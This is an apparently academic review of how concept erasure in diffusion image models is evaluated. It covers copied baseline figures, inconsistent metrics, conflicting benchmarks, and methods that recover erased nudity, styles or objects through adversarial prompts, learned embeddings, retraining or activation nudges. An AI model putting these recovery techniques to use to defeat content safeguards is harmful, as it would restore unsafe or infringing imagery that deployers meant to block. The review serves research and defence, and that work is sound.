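Copying another paper's published score is reasonable when the test is the same, and it can be fairer than a careless rerun. Lu and colleagues copied only the row for Selective Amnesia, used that paper's test settings and marked the row with its source. Copied numbers are harder to recognise in the later papers.

In RealEra's nudity table, every row except RealEra's own has the same counts and CLIP scores as in the MACE paper, including eight rows for rivals and two for unmodified models. Most of RealEra's results on erasing everyday objects also match. Independent runs would not produce so many identical figures. Liu and colleagues cite the MACE paper for the synonyms in their object test, but their description of the nudity test gives no source for the rivals' scores and no threshold. If they scored RealEra at a threshold other than 0.6, its lead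 of 18 detections could come from the detector.

ActErase changes the base model too. Sun and colleagues say they ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5. But their nudity counts for ESD and UCE match the MACE paper's v1.4 counts for ESD-u and UCE in all eight categories. They did not mark these figures as copied, although they marked others in a later table as taken from the TRCE paper. The FID and CLIP scores beside the counts differ from the MACE paper's, so each column appears to combine old nudity counts with new quality measurements.

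Another of their tables gives further reason to doubt that the UCE counts belong there. It shows how many I2P images still contain exposed body parts after erasure, as a percentage of the number before. UCE's figure is 63.17 per cent, and almost all the percentages in that row fit a starting total of 315 images. That would leave UCE with 199 images, and so at least 199 exposed body parts, but its column of counts adds up to only 182. The two tables cannot describe the same run unless they used different detector settings or prompts. The counts for the unmodified model also contain an arithmetic error, since they add up to 669 but the printed total is 665.

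ActErase would still lead ESD and UCE after any plausible correction, since its total is six and their totals are 123 and 182. STEREO's total of nine is much closer to ActErase's, and Sun and colleagues appear to have run that test themselves.

The copied row in the OrthoEraser paper has a different error, which is that the numbers are under the wrong column headings. For SLD, a method that steers generation away from unsafe content, the table lists 47, 72, 3, 21, 39, 1, 26 and 3. The MACE paper has the same eight numbers in the same order, but its columns start with armpits and bellies, while the OrthoEraser columns start with female breasts and female genitalia. As a result, SLD appears to raise the count for female genitalia from 21 to 72, when the MACE paper reports a count of 1. The total is still 212, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

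The count of 646 for the unmodified model appeared earlier in Gong and colleagues' 2024 paper on RECE, along with the same totals for UCE and RECE. Shi and colleagues say they follow the set-up of SNCE, an earlier method that switches off individual neurons, so the numbers may have passed through the SNCE paper. The literature thus contains at least two sets of nudity scores, one starting from 743 and one from 646, and the OrthoEraser table mixes them.

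Copying can also affect the measurement of image quality. Shi and colleagues define FID as the shift from the original Stable Diffusion, and they report 1.15 for OrthoEraser, 16.64 for the next best methods and 16.88 for ESD. Kil and colleagues also used the original model as the reference and obtained 4.91 for ESD. Lu and colleagues used photographs as the reference and obtained 14.41 and 15.10 for the two versions of ESD. Some of the other methods' scores in the OrthoEraser table may also use photographs. If so, much of OrthoEraser's apparent advantage would come from the change of reference.

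### First guess, third guess or fifth guess

Tests of whether an artist's style has been erased replace NudeNet with a classifier that guesses the artist, and the result depends on how many of its guesses count. Sun and colleagues reported results for the first guess, the first three and the first five, because the first guess alone barely separated the methods. The first guess was right for 20 per cent of the unmodified model's Picasso images, but Picasso was among the first three guesses for 98 per cent. For Leonardo da Vinci, the first guess was never right, even before erasure, so even a method that does nothing would get a perfect score for erasing his style on that measure.

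The best method for erasing Picasso depends on how many guesses are counted. Lower scores are better. When only the first guess counts, six methods tie at zero. With the first three, TRCE does best at 12 per cent, while ActErase and STEREO both score 14. With the first five, STEREO does best at 18 per cent, followed by ActErase at 30 and TRCE at 34. Each artist has 50 prompts, so a gap of two percentage points is probably a difference of one image.

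Results can differ even when papers use the same rule. Kim and colleagues also counted Van Gogh's style as present if his name was among the first three guesses, and both teams took their classifier from earlier work on an attack called UnlearnDiff. The ReCARE and ActErase papers report similar results for UCE, 20.6 and 20 per cent, but very different results for ESD, 0.4 and 68 per cent. The base models differ slightly (v1.4 and v1.5), as do the prompts. Kim and colleagues describe a generic request for a painting in Van Gogh's style, while Sun and colleagues combined his name with the titles of paintings. Perhaps ESD stops the model from responding to the name but not to a famous title. The two teams may also have trained different versions of ESD.

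Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for the share of images that still show the target. Sun and colleagues divide the number of images that show the target after erasure by the number before. If an unmodified model shows the target in 40 of 100 images and the edited model in 20, the rate is 20 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second.

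### Changing the evaluator

Kil and colleagues replaced NudeNet with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can answer questions about images. It gives each image one of four labels: safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. An image is not relevant if it has lost the subject of the prompt, for example when no recognisable person remains. The main score, the safety rate, is the share of images labelled safe or partial violation.

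The same labels can produce very different rankings, depending on the measure. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 prompts designed to make models generate nudity after it has been erased, RECE ranks first by full violations, with none, while EBSG produced them in 2.5 per cent of images. But the evaluator judged 45.6 per cent of RECE's images not relevant, which lowers its safety rate to 54.4 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for EBSG. By safety rate, RECE ranks eighth among the 12 safeguards and settings in the table.

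The results for illegal activity are more extreme. RECE reduced full violations from 65 per cent to 1.7 per cent, yet its safety rate was 13.3 per cent, lower than the unmodified model's 31.7 per cent. The evaluator labelled 85 per cent of RECE's images not relevant, a label that Kil and colleagues note covers both useless images and acceptable pictures of something else. A company that only wants to prevent illegal content might accept either. The safety rate favours methods that keep the scene and replace the harmful part, which is what EBSG is designed to do.

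Counting "partial" images as safe also raises the safety rate. On I2P prompts for sexual content, the unmodified model has a safety rate of 68.3 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its images are labelled "safe". Kil and colleagues publish the separate figures, so readers can calculate a stricter rate.

The evaluator agreed with human judgements on 82.6 per cent of 328 items. Agreement was 93 per cent for sexual content but only 70 per cent for harassment, so small differences between methods are less reliable for harassment. Even so, most papers do less to validate their detectors.

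Preservation scores can also change with the evaluator. Kim and colleagues' CARE score measures whether a harmless concept that appears alongside the target survives erasure, such as a person when nudity is erased. CLIP compares each image with that concept's name and 80 unrelated object names, and the score is the share of images for which the concept's name is the best match. Across several targets and methods, this score correlated strongly with human annotations (0.905).

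Kim and colleagues recomputed the CLIP-based score with SigLIP, a similar model, and concluded that the order of the methods stayed consistent. Their table does not support that conclusion. AdvUnlearn has the second-lowest CLIP-based score, 0.36, and the highest SigLIP-based score, 0.80. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.3. If 0.80 is a misprint for 0.08, which would fit their description of AdvUnlearn as the weakest method, the correlation rises to about 0.7. Even then, MACE would fall from first place with CLIP to fifth with SigLIP.

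### Why authors choose the comparisons they do

The simplest reason for a short list of baselines is computing time. Sun and colleagues compared seven methods, including their own, on nudity, three artists and four objects. They measured image quality with 30,000 images for each method and concept, or about 1.7 million images in total. At the speed they report, roughly 0.8 seconds per image, generating them would take one graphics card about 16 days. Some baselines also take long to train. Kim and colleagues needed 21.8 hours to train AdvUnlearn, compared with half an hour for ReCARE. Computing time is a weaker reason for copying nudity counts, because a method can produce one image for every I2P prompt in about an hour.

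Missing code further limits the choice of baselines, especially on newer base models, where few methods have an official version. Even when code is available, the test may not be fair. When Sun and colleagues ran AdaVD, 582 of 665 detections remained, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 14.96, less than half that of the unmodified model. They attribute the damage to how AdaVD separates the target from the rest of a prompt. A faulty set-up could produce the same numbers, and a result from AdaVD's developers on the same test would help show whether the method or the set-up was at fault.

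Space in the main paper is limited, and readers who skip the appendices can miss results. Kil and colleagues put their NudeNet scores and their comparisons with four recent methods, including TRCE, in appendices. Kim and colleagues left one attack out of their main table "for clarity" and reported it in an appendix.

ActErase appeared only two months before OrthoEraser, so its absence from Shi and colleagues' tables in the OrthoEraser paper is unsurprising. The absence of TRCE, published in 2025, is harder to explain. On I2P prompts for violence, Shi and colleagues give rates of 40.1 per cent for the unmodified model, 16.7 for ESD and 23.3 for UCE, the same figures that Sun and colleagues credit to the TRCE paper. TRCE scored 3.0 in that paper, and OrthoEraser scored 15.6 in its own. Shi and colleagues write that OrthoEraser surpassed leading methods such as ESD and SNCE, but their own table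 gives RECE a lower, and therefore better, score of 14.2.

Authors most often justify their choices by precedent. Lu and colleagues adopted the nudity test from the Selective Amnesia paper, Shi and colleagues followed SNCE, and Sun and colleagues took their object test from ConceptPrune. Copying every setting from an earlier paper makes a new method's results comparable with that paper's, but not with results from papers that followed a different precedent.

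## What happens to the rankings when many methods take the same test?

When researchers choose which methods and settings to compare their own method against, the obvious remedy is for someone else to run many methods on one test. Several teams have done this for concept erasure. None of the four in the table below entered its own method, which removes one motive for a favourable set-up, but their results still do not produce a common ranking.

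*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the four tests. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept, because people rarely type anything as plain as "a photo of Pikachu". *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on unsafe ("not safe for work") images. Its count of 13 methods includes three strength settings of SLD and two versions of ESD, so ten are distinct. EraseEval, from *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), also uses prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. EraseBench, from *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), tests what happens to concepts that resemble the target.

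| Test | Methods | Targets | Stable Diffusion | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | 7 | 33 celebrities, art styles, characters and kinds of unsafe content | v1.5 | Receler on removal; UCE on image quality and related concepts |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | Nudity, violence, horror | v1.4 | Strongest SLD setting on removal; ESD-u on image quality |
| Fuchi and Takagi | 11 | 18 objects, styles, celebrities and copyrighted designs | v1.4 | Receler for objects and styles; LocoEdit for copyrighted designs; Forget-Me-Not for celebrities |
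| Amara and colleagues | 5 | Objects, artists, subcategories and word pairs | v1.4 | Receler for objects; MACE for artists and subcategories; UCE for word pairs |

### How the leaders compare with their own papers

Receler has the best record on removal. Averaged over four categories in the Holistic benchmark, the target still appeared in 8.6 per cent of its images, compared with 14.3 per cent for ESD, the next best, and 64.9 per cent for the unmodified model. Receler also removed the named target best in three of EraseBench's four groups. These results support the claim of reliable removal in Receler's title, but its record on preservation is weaker. Despite a penalty meant to confine its changes to the target, it came last of seven when Moon and colleagues checked whether the other things named in a prompt still appeared.

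MACE came first in its own paper's nudity test, ahead of ESD-u and UCE. Chen and colleagues ran all three on the I2P prompts with nudity as the only target, and MACE removed about 65 per cent of the nude images. When the target was the single keyword "nudity", ESD-u removed 72 per cent and UCE 49 per cent. With four keywords, including "sex" and "genitalia", ESD-u removed 64 per cent and UCE 65 per cent. MACE therefore has no clear lead in this test, and the order of the other two depends on how the target is worded.

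The same experiment helps clarify the results for two methods whose published nudity scores conflict. Ablating Concepts, which looked useless in one paper and excellent in another, removed about 47 per cent. SPM removed 6 to 8 per cent, which fits its poor result in the ReCARE paper but not its excellent one in the OrthoEraser paper. The comparison is only approximate because these percentages refer to images, whereas the method papers count body parts.

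SLD's performance depends on its strength setting. Chen and colleagues found that it removed 58 per cent of unsafe images at medium strength and 92 per cent at maximum. The Holistic benchmark includes only the medium setting, where SLD ranks fifth of seven on removal. It might well have ranked higher at the maximum setting.

In EraseEval, the top-ranked method depends on the category. Receler ranks first for objects and styles, fifth for copyrighted designs and seventh for celebrities. Forget-Me-Not, which did poorly at removing nudity in earlier papers, ranks first for celebrities. However, several of the gaps between methods are tiny. For copyrighted designs, LocoEdit scores 0.898, MACE 0.897 and Forget-Me-Not 0.896. The removal tests for this category used four concepts and five images per prompt, which is too little data to separate the three methods.

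### Why UCE does well on one test of unsafe content and badly on another

Method papers report that UCE removes roughly two thirds to three quarters of the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds on I2P prompts. In the Holistic benchmark's unsafe category, UCE lowered the share of flagged images only from 64.7 to 60.4 per cent. Chance cannot explain why the drop was so small, because UCE's result had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over five runs with different random seeds.

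The difference in prompts is not the main explanation. Moon and colleagues wrote prompts that elicit unsafe images more often than I2P does, which could make their test harder, but UCE did no better when they used the I2P prompts. The detector flagged 35.6 per cent of UCE's images, slightly more than the 33.9 per cent for the unmodified model.

The detector probably matters more. Moon and colleagues used Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images of any kind, including violent ones. They cite earlier figures for I2P, in which Q16 flagged 37.2 per cent of images as inappropriate, while NudeNet assigned a nudity probability above one half to only 2.8 per cent. On those figures, a method could remove every nude image and barely change the number of images Q16 flags.

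This explanation fits the new prompts less well, because nudity is only one of their three equally weighted themes, alongside violent and disturbing content. If the unmodified model's flagged share is similar for all three, removing three quarters of the flagged nudity images would lower the average by about 16 percentage points, but the average fell by only four. Either Q16 kept flagging images after the nudity was gone, or UCE removed less nudity in this set-up than in the method papers.

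The set-up itself was different. Moon and colleagues edited one model to remove all three themes together, whereas most method papers target nudity alone. Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on I2P:

| Unsafe images removed on I2P | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, erased alone | 65% | 64% |
| Violence, erased alone | 65% | 18% |
| Horror, erased alone | 5% | 2% |
| All three, erased together | 23% | 6% |

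Horror lowers the combined score because it is the most common theme in the I2P images and the hardest to erase, but it does not account for the whole drop. Weighting the three separate results by how often human annotators found each theme gives about 38 per cent for UCE and 26 per cent for ESD-u. Both methods did much worse than that when given all 14 keywords at once. A method's score for erasing unsafe content in general is therefore a poor guide to how well it would erase nudity alone.

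The two benchmarks also rank ESD and UCE in opposite orders. Both test the methods by erasing all the unsafe themes together and then running the I2P prompts. In the Holistic benchmark, ESD reduced flagged images by 44 per cent and UCE did not reduce them. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, ESD-u reduced them by 6 per cent and UCE by 23 per cent. The base models, detectors and target keywords differed, and so did ESD's training, which took 200 large steps in one benchmark and 1,000 small ones in the other. Changing these one at a time would identify the cause.

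Chen and colleagues give stronger evidence for the detector in their comparison. Three experts labelled each of 8,015 images from the unmodified model, and the team chose the automatic classifier that best matched their labels, which was a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture. NudeNet was right about nudity in 81.8 per cent of the images. Only 16 per cent of the images contained nudity, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 84 per cent of the time, despite being useless as a safeguard. A high accuracy figure therefore means little when most images are harmless.

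### Removal against preservation

The trade-off is clearest with SLD, because only its strength changes. As Chen and colleagues raised the strength from medium to strong to maximum, the share of unsafe images removed rose from 58 to 80 to 92 per cent. FID worsened from 24.0 to 27.7 to 33.4, and the CLIP score fell from 25.5 to 24.7 to 23.8.

Differences between methods follow a similar pattern. In the Holistic benchmark, the three methods that removed targets least also preserved related concepts best. The table shows both results. Lower is better in every column except "Related concepts". The last two columns combine the benchmark's measures into an average rank in two ways.

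| Method | Target still present | Related concepts still recognisable | Average rank, nine equal measures | Average rank, half removal and half preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| SLD, medium | 22.8% | 50.2% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1% | 52.8% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 4.9 | 4.5 |
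| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Unmodified model | 64.9% | 59.2% | not ranked | not ranked |

UCE ranks first in the equal-weight average that Moon and colleagues published. Three of the nine measures concern removal (with English prompts, with translated prompts and under attack), five concern preservation, and one is computing time. Removal therefore counts for only a third of the total, a weight that nobody chose deliberately.

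The last column drops computing time and weights removal and preservation equally. Receler comes first, and ESD moves from fifth to third. Without computing time, Receler ranks above UCE whenever removal gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight. A company that must keep a celebrity's face out of a public service would probably set the weight higher, while an illustrator who wants one character gone from a private model might set it lower.

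Another problem with the equal-weight ranking is that the unmodified model, if included, would come second of eight. Its average rank would be 3.9, behind UCE at 3.2 and just ahead of Receler at 4.0. It removes nothing, so it comes last on all three removal measures, but it needs no computing time and does well on most of the preservation measures. With half the weight on removal, it drops to seventh.

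Ranks also hide the size of the differences. Six of the seven methods have aesthetic scores between 5.26 and 5.34, but their ranks run from one to six. On the published averages, ESD beats Selective Amnesia on all nine measures, so it comes out ahead however the measures are weighted. This is true of no other pair among the 21 possible.

The data behind the averages also seem to contain a mistake. Receler's FID is between 13 and 15 for eight of the ten characters, but 26.27 for SpongeBob and 25.46 for Stitch. Selective Amnesia's scores for those two are 26.29 and 25.44, and the two methods' scores for matching everyday captions are also almost identical there. Someone may have scored Selective Amnesia's images under Receler's name. Leaving out both characters improves Receler's overall FID from 15.2 to about 14.6, but it remains fourth on that measure.

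EraseEval avoids rewarding a method that does nothing by multiplying its scores:

M = (M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · M₄)^¼

M₁ measures whether an image still fits the rest of a prompt once the target is removed, and M₂ measures how closely an image from an indirect prompt resembles the original model's. Both are zero if the target is still there. M₃ and M₄ compare the CLIP score and image statistics on everyday captions with those of the original model. A zero on any measure makes the total zero. SDD, a fine-tuning method, had the best M₂ for art styles but scored zero overall because its images for everyday captions had changed too much. This rule suits a user who considers every aim essential, but it is still a choice of weights, and two of the four measures cover preservation on everyday captions.

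### Damage to related concepts

Everyday captions are a poor test of preservation. Every method in EraseEval except SDD kept at least 96 per cent of the original CLIP score on them, and Fuchi and Takagi conclude that such measures hardly distinguish the methods. Receler kept 98.5 per cent after erasing art styles, but it did far more damage in EraseBench, which tests artists similar to the erased one. A classifier recognised the similar artists in 69 per cent of the unmodified model's images, but in only 23 per cent after Receler erased the target artist. The figure was 61 per cent for UCE, 49 for MACE, 40 for ESD and 27 for AdvUnlearn.

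Moon and colleagues tested whether erasing a target also damaged a model's ability to draw the 100 dictionary terms that CLIP places closest to it. After they erased Pikachu, the models often failed to draw a banana, which shares little with Pikachu except its colour. Bananas appeared in eight of ten images from the unmodified model, six from UCE, two from ESD and one from Receler. UCE has the best average on this measure, but it still fails completely on some terms. With Mickey Mouse erased, UCE, ESD, Receler and MACE all produced no recognisable Minnie Mouse in ten attempts, while Ablating Concepts produced nine.

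Part of this damage may come from the settings. Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt as the anchor for every method that needs one, whereas Bui and colleagues got their best results with concepts closely related to the target. A user who chose anchors carefully might therefore see less damage than EraseBench reports, at least with the methods that allow a choice.

Two other benchmarks give similar results. Side Effect Evaluation tests six methods with 5,056 prompts built from objects, their subcategories and their attributes. It finds that an erased object can return when a prompt asks for a more specific kind of it, and that the object's attributes can leak onto other things in the picture. EMMA covers objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and copyrighted material. It finds that methods perform poorly on indirect descriptions of the target and on innocent concepts that look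 like it, and that some increase gender and ethnic bias.

### How much the benchmarks overlap

A newer project, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), is a software library with a public leaderboard. It includes 12 methods and nine measures, and begins with nudity. The library and the four tests in the first table together cover 22 distinct methods. Only ESD, UCE and MACE appear in all five collections, and Ablating Concepts appears in four. Thirteen methods appear in just one. None of the collections includes RECE, which method papers often compare against, or RealEra, ActErase, OrthoEraser, ReCARE or EBSG.

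The targets overlap even less. The Holistic benchmark and EraseEval share five targets: Van Gogh, Monet, Pikachu, Homer Simpson and Emma Watson. Moon and colleagues left ordinary objects out of the Holistic benchmark because few people would want to erase cars, while a third of EraseEval's targets are objects.

ESD, UCE and MACE are the only methods whose order one can compare across the first four tests. All six possible orders occur:

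| Test and measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, target still present | ESD, 14.3% | MACE, 14.8% | UCE, 25.0% |
| Holistic, equal-weight average rank | UCE, 2.8 | ESD, 4.0 | MACE, 4.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, unsafe images removed | MACE, 34% | UCE, 26% | ESD, 5–8% |
| Chen and colleagues, FID | ESD, 18–19 | UCE, 34 | MACE, 51 |
| EraseEval, overall score for objects | UCE, 0.83 | MACE, 0.73 | ESD, 0.62 |
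| EraseBench, overall score for objects | MACE, 70 | ESD, 62 | UCE, 49 |

The rows measure different things, so they need not agree, and the gap between ESD and MACE in the first row is negligible. The last two rows are the most troubling because both combine removal and preservation for objects on Stable Diffusion v1.4, yet UCE comes first of the three methods in one and last in the other. Their scoring does differ, as EraseBench gives credit for removing synonyms of the target and for sparing its lookalikes, while half of EraseEval's score comes from everyday captions.

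The benchmark papers tend to present themselves as the answer to inconsistent evaluation. Amara and colleagues write that a standardised framework is still lacking, and Chen and colleagues call theirs the first benchmark for systematically evaluating the erasure of unsafe content. Chen and colleagues' table of earlier benchmarks misdescribes the Holistic one, listing it as covering objects and styles, with no test of whether unrelated concepts survive. The Holistic benchmark leaves out objects, includes nudity, violence and disturbing images, and has several tests of preservation. Perhaps they relied on an earlier draft. Mansi and colleagues complain of a "fragmented evaluation landscape" and discuss UnlearnCanvas and the Holistic benchmark, but not EraseEval, EraseBench, EMMA or Chen and colleagues' toolkit. In the same month, *I-CARE* (2026) proposed yet another setting, for studying how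 erasing one concept interferes with others.

The benchmarks partly repeat the problem they were meant to solve. Each uses its own prompts, detectors and selection of methods, so scores from different benchmarks cannot be pooled, just as scores from different method papers cannot. The benchmarks are still an improvement, because each one tests all its methods with the same prompts and the same detector.

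A defender of the benchmarks could reply that they test for different failures. One method may erase bananas along with Pikachu, while another may leave a model that still draws Pikachu when prompted in German, and a single test would probably miss one of these faults. I2P alone, for example, would not have revealed the damage to neighbouring artists. On this view, it is useful to know that Receler leads for objects and Forget-Me-Not for celebrities, because few users need to erase both.

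That reply justifies having several benchmarks and explains many of the changes in order. It does not explain why ESD and UCE swap places even when the I2P prompts and the broad aim are the same. It would help if each team published the edited models it tested. Other teams could then run those exact models through their own prompts and detectors, and any remaining disagreement would have to come from the test. The library by Mansi and colleagues already accepts any compatible model without extra code and records the full settings of every run.

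## Do higher scores mean that the concept has been removed?

Even if every team tested the same edited models with the same prompts and agreed on the ranking, the ranking could still mislead. A model that stops drawing in Van Gogh's style may have lost the ability to produce the style, or only the link between the style and the words "Van Gogh". Tests that prompt the model only with his name can't distinguish between the two.

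This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still miss part of its subject. One useful check is whether tests that supposedly measure the same thing agree, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 benchmarks. If low scores on ordinary prompts mean that a concept is gone, the methods that produce those scores should also do well on recovery tests, which try to bring the concept back by other means.

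### Recovery without changing the model

In 2023, Pham and colleagues recovered erased concepts from all seven methods they examined. Without changing the edited weights, they used example pictures to find a new input embedding that made the model draw the target. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the ten erased objects in 0.2 per cent of ESD's images and 2.9 per cent of UCE's. With the new embeddings, the figures rose to 60.1 and 59.4 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for the unmodified model under ordinary prompts. Selective Amnesia ranked fifth of the seven methods on ordinary prompts but had the lowest recognition rate with the new embeddings, at 40.3 per cent.

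To check whether the example pictures had taught the model the concept afresh, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a particular digit. Their technique worked much worse for the digit that the second model had never seen, so most of the recovery probably depended on what the edited models had kept. The pictures still seem to have helped. In a study, 50 participants rated the recovered art styles as closer to the artists' real work than the unmodified model's images. The new embeddings may have added information, or pointed to a style more precisely than the artist's name does.

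Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt steers the picture elsewhere, but the model could still draw the concept. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes less likely to produce the concept, whatever the prompt. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, generating over 100,000 images. Two of the methods are fairly simple. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely, and Task Vector trains a copy to produce more of the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

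The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target concept. The last column gives the percentage for unrelated concepts. In the completion test, the original model did the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model did the rest.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embeddings | Completion | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
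|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The methods score nearly the same on ordinary prompts, but with learned embeddings their scores range over 70 percentage points. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that most existing methods, including UCE and both versions of ESD, rely on avoidance.

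The methods that allowed more of the target concept to be recovered also preserved unrelated concepts better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the learned-embedding and unrelated-concept columns. Some of the resistance to recovery may be damage to the model, since a model that struggles to draw unrelated objects will probably struggle to draw a recovered one.

Recovery tests can have validity problems too. In one of the other tests, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues masked part of a picture of the target and had each edited model fill in the gap. A classifier recognised the target in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, even for gradient ascent, but it classified the whole picture, including the parts that already showed the target. The CLIP score for the filled-in region alone is more informative. It ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unmodified model.

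### Prompts, embeddings and pictures

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three methods on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats. Their main measure is the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of images in which a detector finds the target. The unmodified model scored 96.1 per cent with ordinary prompts. Some tests start from noise computed from a picture of the target, as image-editing software does, instead of from random noise. They computed this noise with either the edited model or the original one, which they included because an outsider may not have access to the edited weights.

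| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings, edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embeddings, original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise from a picture, edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise from a picture, original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Receler's adversarial training evidently works, since adversarial prompts raised ESD's rate by 40 points and left Receler's unchanged. Receler also leads in both tests with learned embeddings. Its lead disappears when generation starts from a picture, and ESD does best in the last row. The rows for noise from a picture used an empty prompt, the hardest of the four prompts that Weng and colleagues tried.

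The picture tests need a control, because the starting noise can encode much of the picture. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, found that a more elaborate version of this technique could reconstruct the target using a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. They therefore added a penalty for generation paths that a working diffusion model would not follow. The revised test suppressed these false recoveries but still recovered concepts across twelve erasure methods. Running the *M-ErasureBench* picture test on a model that had never learned the target would show how much the picture contributes to those rates above 90 per cent.

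### Retraining after erasure

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether light retraining restores an erased concept. They gave ESD and UCE models a few hundred training updates aimed at the erased concept, which took under seven minutes on one graphics card. The unmodified model scored 74.9 per cent on recognition of ten objects. Retraining raised ESD's score from 0.5 to 76.7 per cent with one method and to 47.0 per cent with another. It raised UCE's score from 11.2 to 48.8 and 58.3 per cent, respectively. (The paper's text gives 59.03 instead of 48.8, but the ten results in its table average 48.8.)

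These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because retraining can also teach a concept to a model that never knew it. They don't show how quickly such a model would learn the concept from the same retraining. Some of the scores also suggest that retraining did more than undo the erasure. A retrained ESD model scored 0.971 on a measure of similarity to Caravaggio's style, while the unmodified model had scored only 0.226. One kind of retraining reduced recognition of golf balls in the UCE model from 68.5 to 15.0 per cent.

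Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, provide stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because their retraining did not use the erased concept and so is very unlikely to have retaught it. After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained each model further on pictures of other celebrities. Recognition of the erased people rose from 14 to 95 per cent for ESD, from 0 to 69 for EraseDiff and from 4 to 39 for MACE.

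UCE stayed below 1 per cent in the same test, although it did worst against learned embeddings in the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. General damage to the model might explain the low score. In the SPEED paper, a UCE model with 100 celebrities erased could draw few others. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings where the models remained useful, and UCE was also stable when they erased only three objects, rising from 2 to 3 per cent. Its results for unsafe content were stable too, at 65 and 67 per cent, but the initial erasure had left much of that content in place.

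In November 2026, *Erased but Recoverable* tested seven methods by erasing guns and then teaching each model to draw a particular dog. The success rate of prompts for a gun rose from 2 to 24 per cent for ESD, but only from 8 to 10 per cent for UCE. It rose from 0 to 6 per cent for the paper's own method, SHACE. During erasure, SHACE does not change the 30 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) that vary least during retraining.

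Leaving some heads unchanged clearly helps, since the rate rose from 0 to 34 per cent without this step. Choosing the most stable heads matters less than you would expect from the method's name, Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure (SHACE). The rate rose only from 2 to 4 per cent with 30 random heads, and from 0 to 4 per cent with the 30 least stable heads. The choice did matter against one type of adversarial prompt, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time after retraining with SHACE's heads and 42 per cent with random ones.

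### Looking inside the model, and automating the search

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break this activity into many separate features. They identified features that responded less to the target after erasure, then nudged the edited model's activity towards the original's. By their criterion, the target returned in 40 of 67 combinations of method and concept: 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted material.

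The total of 40 is generous because Shi, Wei and colleagues ran every combination under two settings and counted it if either succeeded on the same test scenes. The settings separately gave 22 and 37. In a fresh test of cats erased with UCE, the nudge brought back the target in 7 of 48 images, and a random nudge in none. This result fell short of their own threshold for recovery, although the same combination had reached 76 per cent in the main experiment. They also warn that the nudge carries information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt omits it. A successful recovery is therefore evidence that the edited model still responds to that information, but doesn't measure how much of the concept the model kept.

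Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, automated the search for failures. Their agents read summaries of earlier research, propose a test, criticise it, write the code and use the result to plan the next test. The agents ran ten tests per concept on each edited model. On average, 68 per cent of the tests exposed at least one failure in ESD, 57 per cent in UCE and 34 per cent in MACE. Training ESD for 500 epochs instead of 200 reduced its average to 39 per cent. Much of MACE's advantage over ESD therefore depends on how strongly ESD is applied.

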